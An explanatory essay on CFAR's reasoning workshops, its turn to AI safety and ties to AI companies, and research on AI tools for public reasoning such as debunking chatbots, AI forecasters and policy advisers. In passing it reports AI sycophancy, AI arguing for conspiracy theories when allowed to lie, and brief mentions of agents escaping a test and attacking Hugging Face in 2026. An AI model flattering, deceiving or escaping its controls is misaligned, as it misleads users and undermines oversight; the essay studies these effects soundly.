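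Keys (2015), in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, followed a larger group. Keys, a researcher at CFAR, surveyed 196 people shortly before their workshop and heard from 135 of them again about a year later. These were some of the changes:

| Measure | Change after about a year (d) |
|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Finding that emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or studies | 0.36 |
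| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Solving a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Having useful conversations about one's own thinking and plans | 0.02 (not significant) |

The only usable test of reasoning was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but people tend to miss it because they don't consider the two cases separately. Keys gave the puzzle to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody answered it twice. In the first group 34 per cent got it right, compared with 43 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

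With about 60 people in each half, the study would have had roughly a 30 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the average debiasing course produces. The survey also tested for three other errors, including overconfidence, but the participants as a group showed no clear sign of them even before the workshop. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the workshop improved reasoning.

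The other gains in the table are self-reported. Keys conceded that a workshop recommending planning for obstacles may teach people to say they plan for obstacles. There was also no untrained group for comparison, because creating one would have meant keeping willing customers away for a year. People who sign up when their lives feel stuck will often feel less stuck a year later even without the workshop. Keys asked five colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives, and their guesses were split.

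Keys found that people who answered after 15 months had not improved more than those who answered after six, so steady personal growth is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. Keys also found that the effects would shrink by about a third if the 61 people who never answered had not changed at all.

A recent participant's account, *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, compares these gains favourably with the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3. That comparison is unfair because the antidepressant figure counts only improvement beyond that of patients on a placebo, and CFAR had no equivalent group. Kuhn, who reviewed an earlier workshop a year after attending, doubted that it had improved their reasoning much, except by giving them more time, motivation and energy to reason. Kuhn also wished the workshop had taught more habits of reasoning and fewer habits of action.

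### The turn towards AI safety

In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety. CFAR said its new mission was to train a select few who seemed especially well placed to do good. It had in mind AI researchers and graduate students, members of the effective altruism movement who were choosing careers, and enthusiasts who wanted to work out how to think about confusing subjects like AI safety. One reader reasonably asked for evidence that these people were better placed to help than other equally intelligent people in rich countries.

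Salamon's reason was that people's limited ability to think well together held back progress on AI safety more than a shortage of supporters did. Making AI safe was an unsolved research problem, and nobody yet held views that would solve it if widely adopted. CFAR would therefore teach people how to find the truth rather than promote its staff's current views. Salamon called this "Brier boosting", after the score used in forecasting tournaments, although a lower Brier score is better.

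The argument for training a small number of people makes sense for research. A few people who notice that a popular approach can't work may save everyone years of work, while a thousand people who can repeat the case for AI risk won't necessarily find a way to control an AI system. The argument is weaker for politics, where the number of people who support a law matters even if most of them can't explain it.

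### Would it teach only the reasoning that suited it?

Some donors and members objected at once. One donor, a lawyer who worked on homelessness, feared that staff who all cared most about AI would discover and teach only methods of reasoning that led people to care about AI. This could happen without anyone being dishonest, because the staff would probably distrust a technique that made guests doubt that AI was the most important problem and keep one that made them more concerned about it.

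The lawyer added that AI safety was a particularly bad subject on which to test methods of reasoning, because people who work on AI risk may not find out that they are failing until it is too late, whereas people who work on global warming can check the temperature. The lawyer welcomed some workshops for AI researchers but did not want them to become CFAR's whole purpose. Another reader suggested separate organisations for reasoning in general and reasoning about AI. A supporter of the change replied that people can plan together more easily when they know they all share a goal, which is true but doesn't make their shared beliefs more accurate.

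Salamon answered that staff could not honestly claim to have no views and that CFAR was too small to serve every cause equally. Staff could still give guests all the information they would want, even information the staff thought misleading, and introduce them to capable people who disagreed. They should also avoid any method that would work less well if guests knew how it worked. CFAR would keep running general workshops too, partly because it needed the income.

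These were good rules, but CFAR did not always follow them. At the end of 2025, Salamon told readers of CFAR's fundraising appeal that she had been frightened about AI all the time and had paid most attention to guests who might do AI safety work, donate or spread the community's culture. She said she had sometimes withheld information about how CFAR worked so that outsiders couldn't criticise its plans. She also worried that guests who got used to deferring to instructors about what to do with their own minds might later defer to a cult leader.

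The lawyer was therefore right that the cause would affect the teaching, though the clearest damage was to how staff treated people. There is no good evidence on whether guests' beliefs about AI became less accurate. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and wrote its handbook, made a more serious complaint. Commenting on CFAR's announcement that workshops would resume, Sabien advised people not to attend, saying that some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests. Sabien gave no details, but thought this had not seemed a problem for at least 95 per cent of participants.

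### A smaller organisation

In 2020, Salamon came to think that much of her work at CFAR, and much of her recruiting for Yudkowsky's institute, had relied on getting many people to adopt the same picture of the world, and that this was of little use. The 2016 plan was meant to avoid a similar fault. CFAR then did little in public for about five years.

CFAR says its November 2025 workshop was its first standard workshop since 2022. A second followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and in June 2026 CFAR announced another for that autumn in the San Francisco Bay Area. About two thirds of the material at the new workshops is old. The instructors now work very part-time, partly so that they can consider closing CFAR without losing their livelihoods.

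The purpose has changed much more. The relaunched CFAR does not try to recruit people to AI safety or win their support for particular AI policies. Salamon wants guests to judge a technique by whether it visibly helps them, and not to make sacrifices because doing so might somehow help with AI. This makes the teaching more honest and easier to test, but it removes most of the reason for people worried about AI to fund CFAR. Such people gave most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020, and Salamon did not know whether it could survive without them.

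### What drew people in

The strongest evidence that CFAR affected AI safety comes from the careers of its alumni. In a set of case studies, CFAR (2017) reported that four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute had attended its workshops or an early version of them. The institute, which works to reduce risks to humanity's survival, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for leading AI researchers and people who worked on safety. The conference led Elon Musk to give $10 million for safety research. One founder, Victoria Krakovna, met DeepMind's leaders at the conference and later joined the company's safety team.

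To find out how common such stories were, CFAR (2017) surveyed its 894 former guests. From the answers, staff judged that 159 people, or 18 per cent of those surveyed, were on a valuable path, were doing substantially more good than before and owed a significant part of the change to CFAR. Of these, 28 had taken concrete steps towards a technical career in AI safety but did not yet have a job or a record of work in it, and 32 were included mainly because of donations. The true number could be higher, since about half of those surveyed did not answer, or lower, since CFAR was assessing its own results.

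CFAR then looked closely at 22 of its most influential former guests, after leaving out five whose paths it had not much affected. Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came, and it was already a major interest for eight of them. Most of the 22 had also struck the staff as unusually promising on arrival. CFAR was evidently good at finding such people, as forecasting tournaments are, but this doesn't show that its training produced their abilities.

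Some guests estimated what they would have done without CFAR. Patrick LaVictoire, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, guessed that CFAR had raised the chance of his working there from 30 to 60 per cent. If so, there was an even chance that he would have worked there anyway. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that she would never have joined without CFAR. Scott Garrabrant thought he would most likely have arrived about half a year later. These estimates are sensible, but nobody can judge well what they would have done in other circumstances.

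Open Philanthropy's broader 2020 survey, described in Eli Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021), covered a little over 200 people whom its staff had picked because they were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work on humanity's long-term future. Many credited friends, student groups, 80,000 Hours or writing from Yudkowsky's circle. Their answers are good evidence that such people had read the writing and been to the groups, but can't show how many would be doing other work if the writing and the groups had never existed.

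Surveys of this kind leave out people who attended a workshop and lost interest, and people who might have joined the field but found its culture off-putting. They also can't show how much credit each organisation deserves. Suppose a student reads LessWrong, takes advice from 80,000 Hours, attends a CFAR workshop and becomes a safety researcher. If all three were necessary, each organisation can truthfully say that the student would not be a researcher without it, and a donor who adds up their claims will count three researchers instead of one. If any one of them would have been enough, the student would have become a researcher without CFAR. The student could give the same survey answers in both cases.

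A lottery would give a much better answer. When a workshop has more suitable applicants than places, the organisers could admit some at random and, five years later, compare their careers with those of the applicants they turned away. CFAR's trial in 2012 showed that random admission was possible, but it was too small to show whether the workshop affected careers.

### Wisdom before capability

Even a reliable count of new researchers would not show that they had made AI safer. The fifth premise holds only if people who learn to reason better make decisions that lower the risk on balance, and people who reason well can also build AI faster.

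Salamon had helped set out a standard for judging this before CFAR's first workshop for AI researchers. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, and Salamon called for "differential intellectual progress", or advancing knowledge that reduces risk faster than knowledge that increases it. They argued that AI safety research should outpace capability research, so that the first AI systems cleverer than people would be safe. They drew on Bostrom's earlier idea that societies should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, even if they can't stop any of them. Brian Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), applied the argument more widely, suggesting that wisdom and better social institutions should advance faster than technology.

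An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose that, at the present pace, researchers will need 20 years to learn to make very powerful AI safe but only 15 to build it. If training in reasoning makes everyone 25 per cent faster, the safety work will take 16 years and the building 12. The safety work will still finish too late, and governments will have three years less to prepare. If only the safety researchers become 25 per cent faster, they will finish one year late. If the people building AI do not speed up at all, the safety researchers must become a third faster to finish in time.

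Even CFAR's admirers have claimed less than this. Taylor estimated that CFAR had made her 15 to 20 per cent more productive. Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, attributed 5 to 10 per cent of its research output to what staff had gained from CFAR. Recruiting safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field might help more than making existing ones more productive.

The example is too simple because researchers learn a good deal about safety by studying powerful systems, so they can't complete all the safety work before anyone builds them. But this doesn't justify speeding up both kinds of research equally, because researchers need enough time with each generation of AI to learn from it before the next one arrives.

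By this standard, a workshop for machine-learning engineers does good only if it helps safety more than capability. Teaching them general reasoning may not meet it, because an engineer who gets better at noticing when an idea has failed will also use that skill to make AI more powerful.

### Help for the AI companies

The people who warned about AI helped create the companies that now lead in building it. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became one of their first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested in DeepMind. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

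OpenAI has similar origins. Musk co-founded it in December 2015, less than a year after his grant for safety research, partly because he did not trust Google with such a powerful technology. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, hoping to influence its approach to safety. In February 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but Metz's account supports the claim about DeepMind.

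CFAR had a much smaller role. Tallinn invested in DeepMind before attending a workshop in 2013, so the workshop can't have caused that investment. The writings and friendships from which CFAR grew probably mattered more than its classes. But CFAR's evaluation shows that its staff worried little about this kind of influence. The survey had no way to record that someone had made the world more dangerous. When CFAR counted the people who were doing more good because of its workshops, it put those who had worked with DeepMind or OpenAI in the same category as those who had worked with charities.

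People who think this influence raised the risk argue that it sped up AI development and increased competition. Early money and talented staff went to companies trying to build human-level AI when few other investors took the idea seriously. Each new company gave the others a reason to hurry. The founders of OpenAI distrusted Google, and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly over safety, but both groups added another competitor. Even a careful new company makes it less likely that every developer will hold back when it should.

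Safety research has sometimes sped up AI development as well. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two results is better. Christiano had long been concerned about AI risk and hoped the method would help AI systems do what people want. It did, and that also made chatbots far more useful, which helped set off the commercial race that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022.

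But powerful AI would probably have arrived without any of these people. The Toronto researchers whose image-recognition system set off the boom in 2012 were not part of this circle, and neither were most of the Google team that in 2017 invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google had the money and computers to continue. Without the warnings, the leading companies might have reached the same point a few years later with hardly anyone working on safety.

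Some evidence suggests that the warnings changed how companies behave. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied the development of more powerful systems to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. The employees who signed the open letter in July 2026, and the executives who backed a slowdown that September, made a request that companies rarely make. People who had spent years thinking about AI risk were well placed to make it and to be believed.

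Such influence has often failed when it conflicted with a company's plans. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after investors and most of the staff supported him. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2026 OpenAI's safeguards failed to prevent its agents from attacking Hugging Face.

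Nobody has measured how much the circle has reduced the risk or how much it has increased it. Suppose that greater care at the leading companies has cut the risk by a fifth. If the faster pace and stronger competition then raised it by a quarter, the two effects would cancel out, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Either figure could reasonably be half or double that amount, so the evidence does not show whether the circle's overall influence has been good or bad.

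The case for training a few influential people depends on this balance far more than the case for teaching the public does. A school pupil who learns to judge health claims is unlikely to start an AI company, but the people CFAR most wanted to reach were also the most able to start, fund or staff one. The relaunched CFAR mentions this danger. Salamon hopes that people who keep checking whether their work produces results they feel good about will be less inclined to "enable AI companies", but calls this "only a hope".

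## AI tools as a faster way to improve reasoning

A school course would take decades to reach people in power, but software spreads much faster. Hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots questions, and a company can change its chatbot's answers for every user within an afternoon. Some people who want better public reasoning therefore hope that AI itself can bring it about within months.

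In 2024, Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on AI risk, drew up a long list of projects for improving reasoning with AI. He thinks that if AI systems seize power by force, the most likely reason is that somebody underestimated the danger, since very few people want that to happen. Trusted analysis could correct that mistake. Some of the projects would make AI better at answering important questions, for example by training a model only on texts written before a certain date and scoring its predictions of later events. Others would help people find out which AI systems are trustworthy, or restrict the use of AI for persuasion.

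Finnveden also saw a reason to start early. Nobody yet knows which side AI advice will favour in most political disputes, so opponents might still agree on how to test an AI adviser. Once they have seen its answers, the side those answers go against will have a reason to reject the test.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The best-tested tool is a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summed up the belief in a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which had instructions to change their minds by answering the evidence they had given. A control group instead chatted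 with it about something unrelated.

Confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average. In the first of the two experiments, the effect was still there ten days and two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell.

The published figures later needed correcting. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for screening participants. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 believers, which still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent and an effect at two months.

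The same team has since tried to find out why it works. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the conversation with 2,193 people in two experiments and removed one possible cause at a time:

| What participants got | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Full conversation | 10.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
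| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Full conversation | 14.6 |
| One message and no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although the first experiment could have missed differences smaller than six or seven points. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. So the AI's main advantage seems to be that it knows the relevant facts about whatever theory a person brings up, which hardly any human does.

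The method also works on politically charged beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Their confidence in those claims fell, and it fell most among the strongest believers. The method can also work quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment in the days after somebody shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging.

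Most people still believed their theory after the conversation. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 23 per cent of those who started on the believing side of the scale ended on the other side, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. The researchers measured this immediately afterwards, so the evidence for a lasting effect still comes mainly from 2024 research. The participants had also signed up for a survey, and outside a study, people who believe a conspiracy theory have little reason to open a chatbot designed to refute it.

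A larger problem is that an AI can present a great deal of evidence against these theories, but nobody has comparable evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe. A chatbot could correct someone who thinks AI still can't do school mathematics, or tell someone who hadn't heard that agents broke out of a test in 2026. It could also lay out the arguments about extinction, but it couldn't show which forecasters are right.

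### Fact-checks and notes on social media

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, relies on a fairly simple algorithm. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X then looks for notes that please people who usually disagree with each other. Its researchers described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version. The algorithm fits this equation to all the ratings, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful:

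rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Suppose the overall average rating is 0.5, the raters are equally generous, and half have a viewpoint of +1 and half −1. If the first half rate a note 1 and the others rate it 0, a viewpoint of 0.5 for the note explains every rating, so its quality is 0. If everyone rates it 1, its viewpoint is 0 and its quality is 0.5. In the published version, a note needed a quality of about 0.4 to appear under the post.

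Community notes reduce the spread of false posts, but they arrive late. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared about 40,000 posts that had proposed notes with estimates of how those posts would have spread without notes. After a note appeared, people reposted the post about 46 per cent less. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was less than 12 per cent, because most of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

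AI could help shorten this delay. Since July 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. This seems sensible, because the AI does the slow work of finding sources but can't publish anything that only one side likes. But if volunteers take just as long to rate the notes, faster writing will remove only part of the delay.

Users also ask chatbots directly to check posts. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, examined about 1.7 million such requests on X, made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, the chatbots agreed with professional fact-checkers 55 and 58 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the professionals agreed with one another (64 per cent).

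An accurate fact-checker can still fail to help its users. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), showed people headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts were no better overall at telling true headlines from false. It had labelled some true headlines false, and readers believed those verdicts. They also became more inclined to believe false headlines when its verdict was uncertain. Today's models make fewer such mistakes, but readers will still accept the ones they can't spot.

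### Forecasts made by AI

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that takes it through the task step by step. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a system from the company Cassi AI that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards irrelevant or outdated results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

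Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI forecasting system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7 per cent chance, with 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent. Hiring a team of human superforecasters to answer the same question takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

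The newest comparison with leading human forecasters is Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026. Metaculus has repeatedly matched a team of its ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
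| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The humans won narrowly in the summer, but scores varied so much between questions that the gap doesn't show they were really better (p = 0.935). In about a year, the bots have gone from clearly losing to being hard to tell apart by score from some of the best human forecasters. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

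ForecastBench gives nearly the same result using a different method. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI systems score 68.8, and ordinary people average 62.8. A perfect score is 100, and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. A forecaster who gave a 68.9 per cent chance to each event on a list, all of which then happened, would score 68.9.

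Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round of forecasts in 2024, so the benchmark has to estimate how those people would do on today's questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that on questions taken from prediction markets, the benchmark gives entrants the current market price, and none of the 527 had reliably beaten it. A system could therefore do well on those questions largely by copying the price. These are fair objections to ForecastBench, but they don't apply to the Metaculus contest, in which humans and bots forecast the same questions in the same season and the bots couldn't see the humans' answers.

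According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI was significantly worse at conditional questions, meaning questions about what would follow from a particular choice or event. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, AI disasters might be more likely after Congress passes an AI safety law because Congress tends to pass such laws in response to alarming events. To separate cause from correlation, the institute is having AI systems forecast a computer strategy game, in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

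AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters have. One reason may be the instructions people give them. For example, Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice works well for most questions about wars and elections, but poorly for questions about AI progress.

### Advisers for officials

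A forecast gives an official one number, while an adviser would also suggest what to do, explain why, and help get it done. Politicians have begun to ask AI for this kind of help. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he used chatbots for a second opinion, and the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, turned out to have asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI.

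In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of advanced AI, used Covid-19 to explain how much further this could go. Local officials in Wuhan had reasons to play down the first cases, because bad news could end their careers. An AI adviser trusted by the national government could have told them to report the cases, and following its advice would have protected them from blame. In the United States, the adviser could have warned the president that the public health agency was blocking other laboratories' tests while its own didn't work. It could also have shown which delays in testing vaccines were avoidable, and the loss of lives, money and votes each would cause.

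Shulman's most original point is that AI advice can protect officials from blame. Cautious officials often choose the option that nobody will punish them for. If everyone knows what an honest and accurate AI has recommended, ignoring that advice becomes the risky choice. Shulman added that most voters wouldn't have to consult the AI, because if 5 per cent did and voted accordingly, they could decide close elections.

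But the example assumes that the adviser is both right and trusted. Governments had plenty of good human advice in early 2020 and ignored much of it. Alexander is pessimistic for a similar reason: every day he sees clever people, including some who build chatbots, post opinions that a chatbot could quickly refute. He also caught himself doing something similar when two AI forecasters put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres, at 1 and 2.2 per cent. People in his own movement were spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside the systems' competence. He may be right, but politicians could use the same reason to dismiss any advice they don't like.

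Trust will be hardest to earn on AI policy. Shulman imagines a government asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting an answer that suits OpenAI. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developers will be tempted to train away any worries their systems express about AI development. Even unfounded suspicion can make an AI less persuasive. In the experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT's corrections of people's mistakes about economics were less persuasive when people thought it politically biased. A politician who dislikes an honest AI adviser's conclusions can therefore make people less receptive to it just by calling it biased.

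Experiments on members of the public suggest that AI could help with parts of the job. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people an AI assistant while they made forecasts. Those with a more advanced assistant were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those with a basic one. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI write statements summarising the shared views of small groups in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But the people in these experiments didn't face the career and election pressures that Shulman's adviser would have to overcome.

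### Could a society become safe for good?

Raymond Douglas, who studies how people might gradually lose control of their institutions to AI, made a more ambitious argument in 2025. Hardly anybody wants the world to end, so if people end it, they will have misjudged the danger, failed to agree on what to do, or been unable to make their institutions do it. There may therefore be some level of reasoning and coordination beyond which a society can remove nearly all the risks it creates, possibly permanently. As AI advances, it will make the world more dangerous but also provide new ways to reason and coordinate. Douglas concluded that helping society reach that level might deserve higher priority than the technical work of making AI systems safe.

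One reader objected that improving a society's judgement is an endless task, because there will always be new problems. Douglas accepted this and described the goal as a tipping point after which a society can keep solving problems as they arise. It's plausible that almost nobody wants a catastrophe, but much less certain that such a tipping point exists. A society might reason very well and still run out of time to solve a hard scientific problem, and competition between developers can lead to catastrophe even when they all understand the danger.

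Suppose a society has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself in each century. Its chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 per cent, and that chance keeps falling towards zero as more centuries pass. Reducing the risk to a constant 1 per cent a century only delays its destruction. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81 per cent. To stay safe for good, a society therefore has to get better at handling dangers faster than it creates new ones.

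In 1987 governments listened to scientists and negotiated a treaty to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, much as Douglas would hope. The layer is now recovering. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were affordable. The treaty shows that a society can remove one danger it has created, but gives little reason to think that it will remove the next.

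A better theoretical reason is that good judgement may reinforce itself. People with reliable tools for checking claims will find it easier to choose better tools, and politicians will gain less from lying to them. If the effect is strong enough, small improvements could grow into large ones. The process can also run in reverse, since people misled by their tools are more likely to choose tools that mislead them further.

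The internet is a discouraging precedent. Another reader observed that someone who heard it described in 1980 would have expected unprecedented cooperation and good sense. Douglas replied that today's AI, left to itself, would probably also make things better and worse. A third reader pointed out that the easiest way for a society to coordinate well enough to survive is to live under a dictator. Douglas thinks some concentration of power will probably be necessary, though not an extreme amount. People who want better public reasoning partly as a defence against tyranny may find this hard to accept.

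AI tools may be worth building even if better judgement reduces the risk gradually, with no threshold. The threshold matters mainly to the claim that the tools should come before technical safety work, and there is too little evidence of a threshold to support that claim.

### Persuasion and flattery

A chatbot that can correct false beliefs can also spread them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that was allowed to lie. They told the AI to argue against the theory with some people and for it with others. The AI changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. People who heard the case for the conspiracy found the AI more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

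Some results were more encouraging. A later correction undid the damage. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and one recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But a propagandist can choose a model that doesn't refuse, and won't tell it to be accurate or send people corrections afterwards.

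Making an AI more persuasive can also make it less truthful, even if nobody asks it to lie. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The best training method made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

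AI models can come to flatter users without anyone intending to manipulate them, because users like flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

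In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. A short conversation with a flattering chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred to use the flattering chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but they thought the disagreeing one was highly biased.

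This is a problem for chatbots meant to correct people's beliefs, because correcting someone means telling them they are wrong. Participants in an experiment talk to the chatbot that researchers assign them, but ordinary users can switch to a competitor that agrees with them, so a company that makes its chatbot more honest may lose customers.

Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which researchers repeated the same falsehood throughout a conversation. Between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of the responses affirmed it, depending on the model. The lowest rate suggests that developers can largely prevent this problem. A friendly manner can also mislead users. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that users trusted a more conversational chatbot more,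 even when it was "ridiculously wrong", but became more sceptical when they were given a way to check its claims.

### Better answers and better reasoners

Most of these tools give people better answers, which doesn't necessarily make them better at reasoning. Someone whose AI reports a 7 per cent chance has an excellent estimate but may have no idea how to make one themselves. Harford compares this with having an AI write an essay, where the text may be very good but the person who asked for it has missed the thinking involved in writing it. He notes that people who take part in forecasting tournaments tend to become less politically polarised, an effect that an $8 AI forecast is unlikely to have.

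Relying on AI can even leave people less skilled. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), ran a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam where no one had a chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. They did 127 per cent better in practice, but only about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot.

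Adults are affected too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with it averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67 per cent. Experienced people may also lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After some months of working with AI, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study had no control group, so something other than AI may explain part of the drop.

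These experiments show a plausible way that people could become worse at judging evidence about public affairs, though none tested whether this happens. They also suggest that a tool meant to teach should make its users do some of the work.

For some purposes, better answers are enough, even if users don't learn to reason better themselves. A minister who has to decide on a vaccine order next week needs a good estimate more than a course in statistics. Few people worry that they can't calculate square roots by hand, because calculators are reliable and their makers have no reason to deceive users. AI tools that give advice about AI policy are different, because the company that supplies the tool has a stake in the answer, and users who can't follow the reasoning won't notice if somebody has tampered with the advice.

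Good reasoners may also benefit more from AI tools. In data from the first of the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that people whose self-reported open-mindedness was one standard deviation above average reduced their belief by nearly four points more than people of average open-mindedness. The difference is uncertain because people answered the questions about open-mindedness about 12 days after talking to the AI. If it is real, AI tools and courses in reasoning would each make the other more useful.

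### Whether the tools will arrive in time

The objection that troubles supporters most is that good AI advisers may arrive too late. An AI will need sound judgement about strategy, politics and unfamiliar technology to give governments very good advice on AI, and an AI with such judgement may already be powerful enough to cause the catastrophe it was meant to help prevent. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trusted AI advisers would warn humanity against letting AI improve itself uncontrollably, if that is dangerous, but admits that building them could take longer than building AI that is merely cleverer.

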